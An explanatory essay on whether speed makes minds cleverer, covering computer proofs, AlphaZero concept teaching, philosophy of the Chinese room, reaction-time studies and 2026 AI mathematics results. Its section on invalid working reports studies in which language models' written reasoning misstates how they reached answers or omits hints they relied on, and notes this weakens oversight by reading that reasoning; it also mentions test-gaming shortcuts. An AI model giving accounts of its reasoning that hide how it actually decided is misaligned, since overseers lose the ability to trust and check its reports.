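A smaller puzzle shows how such a proof works. The task is to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that no two numbers of the same colour add up to another number of that colour. Adding a number to itself also counts.

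1. Make 1 red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2.
2. So 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4.
3. So 5 must be blue, because 1 + 4 = 5.
4. If 3 is red, then 1 + 3 = 4 is all red. If 3 is blue, then 2 + 3 = 5 is all blue.

Both choices for 3 fail, and starting with a blue 1 only swaps the colours, so the puzzle has no solution. The proof gives no deeper reason than that every possibility fails, but people don't mind this when there are only a few steps.

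Heule and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning on a far larger scale. They split the problem into about a million parts and gave each to a program that solves 3-SAT puzzles. Symmetry and other shortcuts cut the number of cases to about a trillion, which 800 processors worked through in two days. The proof filled about 200 terabytes. A person checking one case a minute would need almost two million years. In 2017 Heule used similar methods on the sum puzzle with five colours, and that proof filled two petabytes, ten times as much.

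People designed the strategy and understand it well, but they can't explain why the limit is 7,825. Someone may still find a short explanation. Logicians know that in any standard system of mathematics some short statements have only enormously long proofs, but nobody knows whether the statement that the limit is 7,825 is one of them.

People do not have to understand such a proof to trust it, because a separate, much simpler program can check every step. Some scientists still think such a proof leaves the important work undone. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the physicist Janna Levin argues that an answer given as a string of symbols has no meaning for people, and that a result counts as a discovery only once someone has put it in a form people can comprehend.

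That is a reasonable view of what science is for, but it gives little reassurance about what machines can do. An engineer or a machine can use a correct result without knowing why it is true. The triples proof is the clearest example of a route that only speed makes possible, since each step is trivial and the only difficulty is the number of steps.

### When the working does not support the answer

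Language models that write out their reasoning seem easier to follow, because anyone can read it. Reading it helps only if the text at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) checked this working line by line. They trained small language models, each with 124 million parameters, on artificial school mathematics problems. A generator creates each problem with a map of which quantities depend on which, so a program can check whether every step uses the right quantities.

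In one problem, each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut) and 21 salivary glands. There are three more manatees than there are ilea in each manatee, which makes 21. The model has to find the total number of organs in the marsh, using arithmetic that wraps round at 23. Each manatee therefore has 16 organs instead of 39, and the 21 manatees have 14 between them. If the model adds the 18 ilea to the number of manatees instead of to the number of glands, it still gets the right answer, because both numbers are 21, but its reasoning makes no sense.

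The models' training data contained only correct working, for problems with up to 15 operations. Puduppully and colleagues then tested the models on longer problems, using 4,096 at each length.

| Operations | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with invalid working |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had invalid working. Just over half of the 750 contained no mistakes in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the working with the original problem.

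In a second set of experiments, Puduppully and colleagues corrupted the written working used in training. They trained one model on working that belonged to different problems. It wrote about unrelated quantities but still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. A model that wrote no working scored 88%, so the text did not help. Both models must have done the useful computation internally, and this worked mainly for short problems. At 15 operations, the model with mismatched working got only 20% right, while always answering zero would score about 15%.

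Another model learned from examples in which the words and symbols in the first 30% of the sentences had been shuffled. It learned to write jumbled text followed by normal sentences. On problems with 15 operations, it got 75% right, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no working. The text clearly helped the model, even though no reader could have followed all of it.

These experiments measure whether a model's working is valid, not whether it describes what the model did. A model whose working adds manatees to ilea may really have computed the answer that way and got it right by luck. Puduppully and colleagues also warn against assuming that much larger models behave like theirs.

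Studies of larger models have found more direct evidence that a model's explanation can differ from how it reached its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Also in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer depended on a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

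A strange route can also be a trick that works only under test conditions. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reading people's faces, and that it failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Mitchell also describes an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams even without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave away the answers. Such a shortcut would not help with a problem nobody had solved.

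One of the simplest defences against a fast machine is to pause it and read the reasoning it wrote, but misleading reasoning weakens this defence. More time helps a person at least a little with a long chess ending, but if the text does not describe the model's computation, a reviewer could study it for a year and still not learn how the model reached its answer.

A model can leave out only so much, however, because it has to pass the results of a long serial computation through its text. Its text on hard problems must therefore contain useful information, though the experiment with jumbled sentences shows that this information need not be readable.

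### Move 37

The best-known strange move by a machine comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally thought it would give the opponent too much territory along the side. The program had learned to predict human moves from human games, and it estimated the chance that a person would play this move at about one in 10,000. Several commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

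A person can find a move that people would very rarely play. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) treats move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. But two games later Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played by a person, and it won him his only game of the match.

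Go players also learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues assessed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs stronger than any person appeared, the professionals made markedly better decisions and tried new moves more often. For centuries, Go players had overlooked good ideas that experts could use once they had seen them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

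Schut and colleagues tried to do this kind of teaching deliberately, with chess. AlphaZero had learned without seeing a single human game, so it seemed a good place to look for ideas that people had missed. Their method had four steps:

1. Find positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, differing slightly in strength, prefer different moves. The stronger version has probably learned something there that the weaker one has not.
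2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with lines that it rejects. Look for a simple pattern in its internal numbers that is stronger throughout the preferred line. Each such pattern is a candidate concept.
3. Show examples of the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely finds the right moves in such positions. Keep the concept if this version then does better on new examples.
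4. Discard any concept that positions from human games describe as well as positions from AlphaZero's games do.

The third step, which included the search for a suitable earlier version, eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth eliminated 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every thousand candidates remained.

Four grandmasters, each a current or former holder of a world championship title, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They first attempted puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

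| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts they studied, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seemed pointless until several moves later, when AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Because Black's pawn had moved, Black's king was exposed and White stood better. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost. Chess players know all the parts of this plan, such as provoking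 a weakness and giving up material for an attack, but they would not normally combine them this way. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

The experiment is too small to prove much. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group of grandmasters practised on unrelated puzzles. The players may also have learned only to look for odd moves, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters search for such moves all the time.

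Even so, the results support the view that much of what looks alien in a machine's play is unfamiliar rather than incomprehensible. Studies of AlphaZero's internal workings also support this view. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that it had developed many representations that correspond closely to human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues also estimated that, in one late layer, AlphaZero's own games produced only about 5% more variety in internal patterns than grandmasters' games did.

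### The ideas nobody extracted

The researchers could teach only what they had managed to extract, and every stage of the experiment favoured ideas that people could learn. The method found only concepts that correspond to a simple pattern in the network, and the researchers kept only those that another program could learn from examples. The pupils were among the best players in the world. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that such knowledge is often hard to extract and may be hard to understand or learn from.

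Many of the missing 97.6% of candidates probably described familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so their absence does not show that they were beyond human understanding. The experiment shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but it does not estimate how much they could not learn.

The strongest parts of a machine's play may be the hardest to explain in human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack. Or they may only convert a familiar description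 of the position into a choice of move, in which case people would have less to learn from them.

More time and better teaching would probably help. The grandmasters had limited time and could not play on against AlphaZero to see why their own moves failed. But the endgame tables show that complete access to a machine's answers is sometimes not enough to understand them. Since 2018, anyone has been able to look up the right move in any seven-piece ending, yet players still have no explanation of the 549-move win that they could use at the board.

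## Whether a faster mind is a cleverer one

A chess player whose mind ran a thousand times faster could put a year's study into the 549-move win in under nine hours. That study might turn up a plan that other players have missed, or the player might still be baffled at the end of it. A faster mind takes less time over each step, but which steps it thinks of taking depends on its cleverness, the ability to find solutions to hard problems. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far speed can make up for a lack of cleverness.

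### Vinge's dog

In his 1993 essay, Vinge doubted that a thousand years of life would give a sped-up dog any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours.

The world's dogs, perhaps 700 million of them, together live a thousand years every 45 seconds, and no human insight has come of it. But each dog dies after ten or fifteen years and nearly everything it has learned is lost, while Vinge's sped-up dog would keep its memories. It would presumably become a great expert on smells, opening doors and people's moods, but nothing about the way dogs learn suggests that it would ever learn algebra.

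Speeding up a mind is therefore not always enough to make it cleverer. The dog example is weaker evidence about human minds, because people can build on abstract ideas, and a thousand years of human living has added up to a great deal. Vinge also remarked in passing that a dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up. On this view, a faster mind can do more of what its wiring already allows.

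Even a human mind might run out of new thoughts. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, Vinge (1993) argued that a mind of fixed capacity cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop more than a person. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience three thousand years in about 26 hours. Vinge's claim is a guess about something nobody has seen, and more memory or new material might prevent the repetition. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a thousand years of one person's thinking would be worth a thousand times as much as one year.

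### Answers that come too late

Some philosophers hold that speed is part of intelligence. They developed this view while debating the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". In 1980 Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following written instructions. His answers are good enough that people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

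Glymour, in *Buy and Use Thinking Things Through* (1998), replied that Searle could never work fast enough. Timing is part of behaviour, so a reply that takes a thousand years is not conversation, just as a puckering of the lips that takes a year is not a kiss. Even a thousand years would be too short for a person to do a large language model's arithmetic by hand. Producing one token takes at least 10^11 operations, which at one a second, day and night, would take more than 3,000 years.

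Selmer Bringsjord and David Ferrucci suggested giving Searle a computer that would quickly tell him what to do. Glymour answered that the computer would then be running the program, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese would no longer be evidence about whether the thing running the program understood Chinese.

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, compared two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. Dennett held that a creature is not practically intelligent, however complex it is, if it cannot work out what matters in time to look after itself.

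Dennett worried that computers might be too slow. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. He was willing to bet that anything as quick-witted as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would turn out to have an organic brain in control. A single AI chip now performs about 10^15 operations a second, so people have more reason to worry about being slower than machines.

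In Dennett's argument, a mind's speed matters only relative to its surroundings. He wrote that if the important events in the world happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. Extra speed is therefore worthless once a creature can keep up with its surroundings, but those surroundings include its rivals. If a machine can make a thousand moves in a market or a cyberattack while a person makes one, the person becomes less intelligent by Dennett's standard, even though the person's own thinking has not changed.

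### Just as sharp, only slower

In *Mind and Baud Rate*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1989) distinguished two speeds that can be confused in this argument: how fast the parts of a mind exchange information, and how fast a creature must respond to survive. He imagined copying the brain's signals by carrying pennies between pails, perhaps light years apart. Such a mind could not dodge a falling rock, but it might not notice its own slowness, just as characters in a film don't notice the gaps between frames. In a note added in 2000, he suggested that a slowed mind "could be just as sharp, only slower".

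According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Tim Maudlin similarly concluded in 1989 that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking. Steven Pinker compared Searle's room to waving a magnet by hand, which produces electromagnetic waves far too slow for anyone to see. A person who trusted their eyes would wrongly conclude that light could not consist of electromagnetic waves. Slowing thought down may mislead people in the same way about what counts as understanding. In The New York Review of Books in 1995, Searle replied to Dennett's chapter without addressing speed. He objected that Dennett assumed that anything that behaves as if it has a mind must have one.

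Speeding a mind up should not make it cleverer if slowing it down would not make it less clever. A fast computer running the same program as a slow one gives the same answers, only sooner. Some formal definitions of intelligence ignore speed. In the measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, the environment waits for the agent to choose each action, so an agent that thinks for a century scores the same as one that makes the same choices in a second.

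The disagreement is largely about deadlines. Someone catching a falling vase has half a second, so a slow mind will fail however good its plan is. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem has a lifetime. A faster mind could solve all the problems the mathematician would have solved anyway, plus those that would have taken longer than a lifetime. Whether those extra problems include any important ones depends on what a human mind could do with more time.

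### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes that a human mind with enough time and memory can understand anything that any mind can. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

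Deutsch's argument has two parts. The first is that brains, like computers, can in principle run any program, so their only limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both with pencils, paper and computers. The second is that if some fact could be explained only to superhuman minds, then for people it would be no different from the supernatural, and nobody has a good reason to believe in such facts.

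An AI could therefore be faster than people and have a better memory, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand. Even the advantage in speed would be temporary. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Patel, Deutsch says that if a computer could think faster than the brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that anyone could expand human speed and memory so easily. Nobody can do it yet, and a fast machine could accomplish a great deal before anybody learned how.

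Patel also pressed Deutsch on differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which meant they had trouble with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that brain damage can set hard limits, but that for a group this large the difference must lie in what people have learned and wanted to learn. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work.

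The survey gives Deutsch some support. About a quarter of the people at the lowest level were immigrants, many of them probably still learning English, and 62% of the group had not finished high school. Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Deutsch suggested that adults may treat such twins alike because of some trait that researchers have not identified. Patel found this far-fetched. But even if the similarity is entirely genetic, it does not show that low scorers could never understand quantum theory, because their genes might affect only how long they would need.

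### How little universality guarantees

Even if brains can run any program, it doesn't follow that they can understand any idea. Rule 110, the simple system of ones and zeros, can also carry out any computation, but nobody would expect it to explain quantum theory. By the same loose standard, an ant's brain may be a universal computer.

Defenders of Deutsch's view reply that being a universal learner is what matters, not the ant's hardware. People can learn how a universal computer works and then imitate one step by step, but no one can teach an ant to do this. However, it is hard to say who counts as a universal learner. If the ability is all or nothing, there should be a score on some test at which it suddenly appears, and nobody has proposed one. If it comes in degrees, some mind could have more of it than the cleverest person.

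Yudkowsky takes the second view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He accepts that human ancestors crossed important thresholds, such as learning to share knowledge through language and to think abstractly enough for algebra, but he is extremely sceptical that all the big thresholds lie in the past. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if such a young species were already 99% of the way past a threshold rather than 10% or 0.03%. He points out that people cannot rewrite their own mental machinery or carry out long chains of steps without error, and that most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

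He also notes that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can imagine, which is the best evidence for the other side. He considers this evidence weak, and it is, because people could hardly imagine a technology that depended on ideas they could not grasp. For the same reason, introspection cannot settle whether Deutsch is right. A chimpanzee that could reflect on such things might compare itself with an ant and conclude that no mind could surpass a chimpanzee's.

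### Following an idea and finding it

People can understand explanations they could not have come up with themselves. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess learned to use ideas that generations of strong players had not found. Most physics students can follow the theory of relativity, but very few would have discovered it.

Deutsch's argument covers finding a proof as well as following one, but only if there is no limit on time. Without a limit, finding a proof takes no cleverness, because a clerk could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one was a valid proof. The clerk would eventually reach a proof of any theorem that had one. But with 50 symbols there are about 10^1,699 strings that are 1,000 characters long, so neither the clerk nor a machine a billion times faster would ever get through them.

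With unlimited time, there would be no difference between clever minds and stupid ones. When time is limited, cleverness is largely the ability to reach an answer in far fewer steps than blind search would take. On many hard problems, no fixed speed-up can make up for lacking that ability once the problems get large enough.

People can follow a procedure correctly without understanding it. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book said that as a small child he knew some arithmetic and could have learned to perform each operation of advanced mathematics by manipulating the symbols. But he would not have known why he was doing any of it, and if he had forgotten a rule he could not have worked it out again. Another participant said that with endless time and an endless notebook he could compute an astronomically large number by a fixed procedure and still not understand the result.

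People use notes to get around their small working memory, and speed makes notes more useful. A mind that could look up a page in a microsecond would lose little by keeping most of its ideas on paper. The participants object that the understanding would then belong to the person and the notebook together. This matters less for what such a mind could achieve than for what it would notice, because a person who keeps two facts on different pages may never see that they are connected, however fast they can look up each one.

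### A fast mind that builds a better one

Bostrom's idea of indirect reach, that a fast mind could eventually build a better one, offers a way to avoid this question. A speed superintelligence would only have to be clever enough to build a quality superintelligence, and the difference between the two would last only until it had built one.

Speeding up Vinge's dog would not help it rewire itself, because it does not know that it has a brain. A mind has to understand something about minds before extra time can help it improve one. So the claim that each form of superintelligence can produce the others holds only for minds above a certain level, and nobody knows exactly where that level is.

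People are the obvious candidates for being above that level, since they already build AI systems that outperform them at many things. Bostrom's claim is therefore much more plausible for a fast human mind than for a fast dog. But people built those systems as a large civilisation with a long history. A Babylonian mathematician running on a supercomputer might do an enormous number of calculations and still not discover modern science, because Babylonian mathematics would give no hint of where to look. People with brains much like today's lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone invented writing. Even at 10,000 times human speed, that wait would last more than ten years. The comparison is imperfect, since early people were few and had more urgent things to do, but it shows that even a fast mind that eventually finds an idea can take a long time to do so.

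An AI that began with everything in modern libraries would start much closer to the goal. It would know how people had built it, what they had tried, and how they had measured success. The indirect route seems realistic for such a system, although speed would be only one of the reasons.

As a teenager, Yudkowsky expected computer speed to drive progress once machines did the research. By 2013 he thought it fairly unlikely that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, and he expected better algorithms to matter more. An improved method could reduce the number of steps in a thought, so the AI would think faster on the same chips, and an outside observer could not tell this gain in cleverness from a gain in speed.

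### A lead of several centuries

Many people who worry about AI think the distinction between a faster mind and a cleverer one matters little in practice. A cavalry regiment from 1825 would be just as helpless against a modern army whether its opponents were cleverer or only better equipped.

Yudkowsky attributes the difference between the eleventh century and the early twenty-first mostly to time, meaning the chance for one discovery to follow another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody else had learned about electricity. People in the eleventh century never imagined most modern technology, even as something impossible.

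Trying to teach people what a machine knows could show whether it is only far ahead of them or different in kind. A baby from the eleventh century who grew up today could become an engineer, while a dog could not. If a machine were only centuries ahead, people could in principle learn what it knew. But a student who learned more every year would still fall further behind, because a machine that thought a thousand times faster could do another 10,000 years of thinking during ten years of lessons.

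The argument that faster machines could outthink people assumes that thinking for longer keeps producing discoveries at about the same rate. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one participant reported comparing several lists of important advances and finding that the number per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, since scientists can read only a small fraction of what their colleagues write. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last.

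A single fast mind would avoid much of the problem in the first explanation, because it would not have to read thousands of colleagues' papers, but it would run into the problem in the second sooner than people do. If discoveries keep getting harder at that rate, a lead of a thousand years of thought might be worth much less than the thousand years since the eleventh century.

### No single scale

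All these arguments treat intelligence as something a mind can have more or less of. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They argue that any overall score would be arbitrary, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, equally reasonable one might give a very different figure.

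Some researchers call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange". A strange intelligence combines superhuman ability at some tasks with poor performance at others, sometimes within the same field. In image recognition, for example, changes to a picture that people cannot see can make a usually reliable program get it badly wrong. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, which a person would never do, doesn't prove that the program understands nothing. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggested that such programs respond consistently to real patterns in the image that people do not notice. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody takes that as proof that humans lack intelligence.

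If the program ran a thousand times faster, it would still call the strawberry a poodle. When a system's abilities are uneven, greater speed makes its strengths more useful but leaves many of its weaknesses unchanged. This is one reason a machine could be enormously faster than people at mathematics or programming and still need their help with something a child finds easy.

Some minds can still be compared without a single scale. If one mind is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it ranks higher however their abilities are weighted. A sped-up copy of a person would nearly meet this condition, since it could do whatever the original could do and also meet deadlines that the original missed. This is therefore one of the few comparisons that need no weighting, unlike most comparisons between a person and an actual AI system.

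A machine can be dangerous without a high overall score if it is good enough at the tasks that decide a particular contest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that people who look only for humanlike intelligence may miss signs of a very capable system. They also expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things, but this is less certain, because AI developers look for such gaps and try to close them.

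### Reaction times and test scores

Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether quick people are also clever. People who are quick at simple tasks tend to be. In 2001 Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford reported on 900 Scottish adults in their fifties who had taken a general intelligence test and then pressed buttons as quickly as they could when a signal appeared. Faster people tended to score higher on the test. The correlation between speed and score was 0.31 when there was one button and 0.49 when people had to choose among four.

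Most studies find a weaker link. In 2008, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies with more than 50,000 participants in total and found an average correlation of 0.24 between mental speed and intelligence. This means that differences in speed account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores, compared with 24% for the Scottish study's correlation of 0.49.

People with higher intelligence scores can be slower on hard problems. Michael Schirner, Gustavo Deco and Petra Ritter studied 650 people who had worked on visual puzzles of increasing difficulty. In their 2023 paper, they reported that people with higher scores were quicker at the easy puzzles but took longer over the hard ones. They also built computer simulations of brain networks, in which faster decision circuits tended to settle on an answer before combining all the evidence. Part of the difference in the human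 data may arise simply because people who see no way to solve a puzzle often guess and move on.

Frank Goldhammer and colleagues found in 2014 that the link between speed and accuracy also depends on the kind of task. Among about a thousand German adults, those who spent longer on a reading task were more likely to get it wrong, while those who spent longer on a problem-solving task were more likely to get it right. Reading is largely automatic for most adults, so slowness is a sign of trouble. Problem-solving takes time because people have to plan and check.

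Giving people more time resembles speeding up their minds, and it helps less than many would expect. In 2004 Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Edward Curley cut questions from some sections of the SAT, the American college entrance test, to give students up to about 50% more time for each question. Scores rose by less than 10 points in verbal and less than 30 in mathematics, on a scale from 200 to 800. Students who scored 400 or below gained nothing. Extra time apparently helped those who already had some idea of how to answer, much as longer reasoning helps language models most on questions they can sometimes get right.

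None of these results can safely be extended to a mind that runs a thousand times faster. A correlation across people does not show what would happen if one person sped up. Quick reactions and high scores might both come from good health or steady attention, in which case speed alone would not raise the scores.

Healthy adults' reaction times mostly differ by a factor of two or so, which is also far too narrow a range to extrapolate to a thousandfold speed-up. If speed did cause the higher scores, each 15% cut in reaction time might add seven IQ points, roughly what the Scottish correlation would suggest. A thousandfold speed-up equals about 43 such cuts, so it would add some 300 points and raise an average score of 100 to about 400. But an IQ score only describes how a person ranks among other people, and nobody ranks anywhere near 400, so a score that high has no meaning.

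The small gains from extra time on the SAT do not set an upper limit on the gains from faster thinking either. A student with 50% more time can check a few answers, but one who thought a thousand times faster would have the equivalent of about 42 days in a one-hour exam. With some textbooks to hand, that would be long enough to learn much of the mathematics from scratch, so even a student who gained nothing from 50% more time might do far better.

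## What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The mathematics of 2026 offers a more direct test than exam scores, which cannot show what a much faster mind would achieve. AI systems settled questions that able people had worked on for decades, and people can tell that the answers are right without knowing how the machines found them. It is harder to tell whether the machines succeeded through speed, a great many attempts, knowledge of more branches of mathematics than any one person has, or a new idea.

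### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 might try 22 primes before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only one multiplication.

Long proofs are harder to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*. Hales then spent more than a decade getting a computer to check it.

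Lean now does this kind of checking. A mathematician writes a theorem and the steps of its proof, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow from the axioms, earlier steps or theorems already in its library. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the mathematician would write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and their sum as 2(*a* + *b*). A small part of the program, the kernel, does the final checking. Programmers have written separate kernels in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

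The mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has proposed four questions about any proof that someone says Lean has checked, which Xataka lists:

1. Is the statement at the top the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Software can answer the last three questions, but a person has to read the statement. Even an expert reader cannot tell from a successful check whether the argument is new. In August 2026 OpenAI published Lean proofs for ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The proofs had no gaps, but mvidmar reports that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in the manuscript.

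Lean also helps with the search by giving a model feedback on each step, which makes fast guessing worthwhile, but a person or a model still has to think of steps worth testing.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Some of the year's results were hard to find but very easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. According to the conjecture, if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either.

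On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map of three variables that breaks this rule. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with the work leading to the map. It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

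- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

School algebra is enough to confirm that the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Showing that the map keeps neighbouring points apart takes one more short calculation. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant must be the same non-zero number everywhere, and for this map it is −2.

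The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a brute-force search was unlikely to find this map. For a map this complicated, the determinant could contain 1,299 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so three of them have 360, far fewer than the number of terms that must cancel.

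Mathematicians have since found a reason for the cancellation. The product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one is a cubic, which usually splits into three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. A small change to a pair does not create this ambiguity, as long as its two polynomials have no root in common. The counterexample is this multiplication, restricted so that three ordinary coordinates describe all the allowed pairs. Tao still has no completely satisfying geometric explanation of why the restriction works.

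This explanation came after the map, so it does not show how Claude found the map. But some idea must have narrowed the search, because even a billionfold speed-up would have helped little if a machine were trying coefficients blindly.

### Results that people came to understand

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. On May 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements that break this limit. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes how OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. Mathematicians evidently understood the result, because Will Sawin later sharpened it by showing that δ could be 0.014.

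A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in early November. The theorem shows that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer on most inputs. The company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The system was much faster than the people who had tried before it, but Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that experts had since gone through the proof and understood it.

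OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October, and the proof has drawn the best testimony that a machine has produced a new idea. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction. The conjecture concerns networks whose points must be coloured, with a rule on each link that allows exactly one colour at one end once the colour at the other end is fixed. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from networks in which hardly any can. It follows that, for many practical problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard too.

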